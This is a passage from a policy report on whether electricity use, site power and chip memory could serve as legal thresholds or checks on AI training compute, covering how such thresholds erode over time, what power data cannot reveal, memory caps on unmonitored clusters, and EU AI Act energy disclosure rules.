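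A training run can draw this power at more than one site. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, so an overseer who looked only for one enormous data centre could miss a run spread over smaller ones.

### Using energy as a legal threshold

An energy threshold would have one clear advantage over the compute thresholds in current laws, because a utility usually meters the electricity, while developers count their own FLOP.

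To set the threshold, lawmakers would have to convert FLOP into energy. A chip with a peak of 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, running at 40% utilisation, delivers 5.6 × 10¹¹ useful FLOP per joule. For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the chips alone would therefore use 1.8 × 10¹³ joules, or about 5 gigawatt-hours. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to allow for networking, cooling and everything else a site needs, which would bring the total to about 12 gigawatt-hours. Lawmakers would have to specify whether the threshold covers only the chips or the whole site.

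Even a carefully worded threshold would not stay equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP for long. If chips gain 40% a year, the same run takes only 0.9 gigawatt-hours of chip energy after five years. A developer could then do 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP within the original 5 gigawatt-hours. Better algorithms would meanwhile reduce the FLOP needed for any given ability, so the two gains multiply:

**years until escape = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln(g × h)**

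This is the previous section's escape formula with one new term, h, the yearly gain in chip efficiency, here 1.4. T is now the number of FLOP that the energy limit allows when the law takes effect. For an ability that first took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Gain in algorithmic efficiency | Threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | Threshold of 5 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 3.6 years | 2.7 years |
| 10× a year | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
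| 60× a year | 1.0 year | 0.9 years |

The energy threshold always fails sooner than a compute threshold, although the difference is small if algorithms improve quickly. Lawmakers could lower it each year to match gains in chip efficiency, but then it would be a compute threshold in different units.

An energy threshold would also treat similar developers differently. At 30% chip utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 6.6 gigawatt-hours, and at 50% it takes 4.0. A threshold of 5 gigawatt-hours would cover only the developer with lower utilisation, even if both trained identical models. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve the energy without changing the number of operations.

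Energy records would be more useful for checking the compute figures that developers declare. Suppose a site's H100s used 100 gigawatt-hours during a training run. At peak speed they could have done at most 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 40% utilisation they would have done 2 × 10²⁶. If the developer declared 5 × 10²⁵, its chips would have been running at only 10% of peak, and a regulator could reasonably ask why. But the check works only if the regulator knows how much of the site's electricity went into that run.

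### What power figures leave out

A data centre training a new model can look the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that AI companies' power use was split about equally between training, experiments and inference. Several companies may also share a site. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of Colossus 2, and says the terms of such arrangements are often secret.

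At the largest sites, an overseer can no longer infer much from computing capacity about whether a particular model passed a threshold. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2's capacity at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the whole site could do 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about two and a half hours and 10²⁶ in a day. But its owner could also use the site only to serve chatbots all year.

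Capacity also differs from use. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, according to Epoch AI, and satellite photographs show construction much better than activity. Heat-sensing satellites may help, and the Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, whose images show details about 3.5 metres across. A utility's hourly records might also help, since customers' demand rises and falls over the day, but an operator can even out this pattern by running experiments in the quiet hours.

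A data center's power is only a rough guide to the computing capacity of its chips. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 21% less IT power than New Carlisle but about 25% more computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimates. Such estimates often depend on assumptions about which chips an owner was buying at the time. Electricity records also can't show how good the resulting model is. GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

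Many regulated training runs are also too small to stand out. The table below gives the power that a whole site would need to finish a run in 90 days, using the conversion above and Epoch AI's factor of 2.5:

| Training compute | Site power with H100s | With chips five years better |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6 MW | 1 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 57 MW | 11 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 570 MW | 107 MW |

Epoch AI generally tracks sites that will have at least 100 megawatts of IT power when complete (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). A developer could therefore train a model above either the European or the Californian threshold at a site too small for Epoch AI to track. Epoch AI estimates that its data cover 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

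Running a finished model takes far less power still. GLM 5.2, which matched experts on more than half of its professional tasks, ran on eight GPUs. If these were H100s, they would draw at most 5.6 kilowatts, less than many home chargers for electric cars. Satellite images and electricity bills are therefore little help in finding who is running a dangerous model once copies have spread.

### Capping memory

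Memory could be a better basis for rules on small clusters, because a model has to fit in memory before anyone can use it. Barnett discusses this as a response to distributed training, in which many small clusters train one model together. Under the international agreement he describes, each cluster might be small enough to escape monitoring even though their combined compute was well above the limit. One possible remedy is to cap the memory of each unmonitored cluster.

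Training needs much more memory than inference. The computers have to store corrections to the parameters as well as the parameters themselves, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter with a common method. A finished model can take as little as half a byte per parameter. If each cluster's memory were capped at one terabyte, about as much as 12 H100s have, a cluster could hold everything needed to train a model of about 60 billion parameters. Developers of a larger model would have to divide it between clusters, which would need to exchange data constantly over slow connections.

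But the same cluster could run a trained model with well over a trillion parameters, so the cap would do much more to prevent unmonitored training than unmonitored use. Lowering it enough to prevent both would affect a great many ordinary computers.

Faster chips would not let a larger model fit under the memory cap, but the models that do fit would become more dangerous as small models improve. If the parameters needed for a given ability halve every 11 months, the slower of the two rates discussed earlier, an ability that first needed 600 billion parameters would need only 60 billion after about three years. Rare facts are harder to compress, so abilities that depend on them might stay out of reach for longer. Barnett accepts that a memory cap might not be enough. Governments might also have to reduce the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, which would make tracking harder and more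 intrusive.

An overseer can't see memory from a satellite, so enforcing a cap would require records of who bought which chips. Barnett notes that only a few companies make high-bandwidth memory. Governments could therefore record new supplies at the factory fairly easily, but finding chips that these companies had already sold would be much harder.

### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models, including many below the compute threshold, to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (*Annex XI*, 2024). A developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

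The details are in a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. Its *Model Documentation Form* has fields for training energy (in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures), training compute, and the number of days the chips ran. With all three figures, a regulator could carry out the check described above. However, a developer may enter "N/A" for energy if it can't estimate the figure because a cloud or hardware company has not supplied critical information.

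Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argues that this exemption breaks the law (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The EU's Ombudswoman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to respond to the complaint (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

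For inference, the developer reports computation on the form instead of energy. It chooses a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and gives the FLOP used and the hardware the task ran on. For the 20-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, the answer would be 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. That takes about 8 watt-hours on an H100 at 10% utilisation. With a single user, utilisation falls to about a third of one percent, and the same formula gives about 240 watt-hours, though it overestimates energy when utilisation is this low. The form also has no field for a benchmark score on the task, so nobody could use the answer to work out energy at a fixed score.

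The public sees this information only if a developer chooses to publish it. The EU's AI Office and national authorities receive it only when the AI Office requests it, and they must keep it confidential. The code encourages developers to consider publishing it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, which reproduces the text.

These disclosures are therefore neither public enough nor detailed enough to build the indicator. Even a regulator with every completed form would know more about the energy used to train models than about the energy they use per task. A training energy figure estimated from FLOP would also provide no information beyond the FLOP count.

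Better rules may follow. In spring 2026 the Commission consulted developers on how to measure energy use in training and inference, as part of a study that could lead to an energy label for AI (Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*). The most useful change for forecasting would be to have every developer run the same benchmark under a stated load and report the score, the tokens used and the electricity the whole server consumed. The AI Office may not need a new law to collect these figures, since companies that signed the code agreed to provide additional information when the office needs it to do its job.
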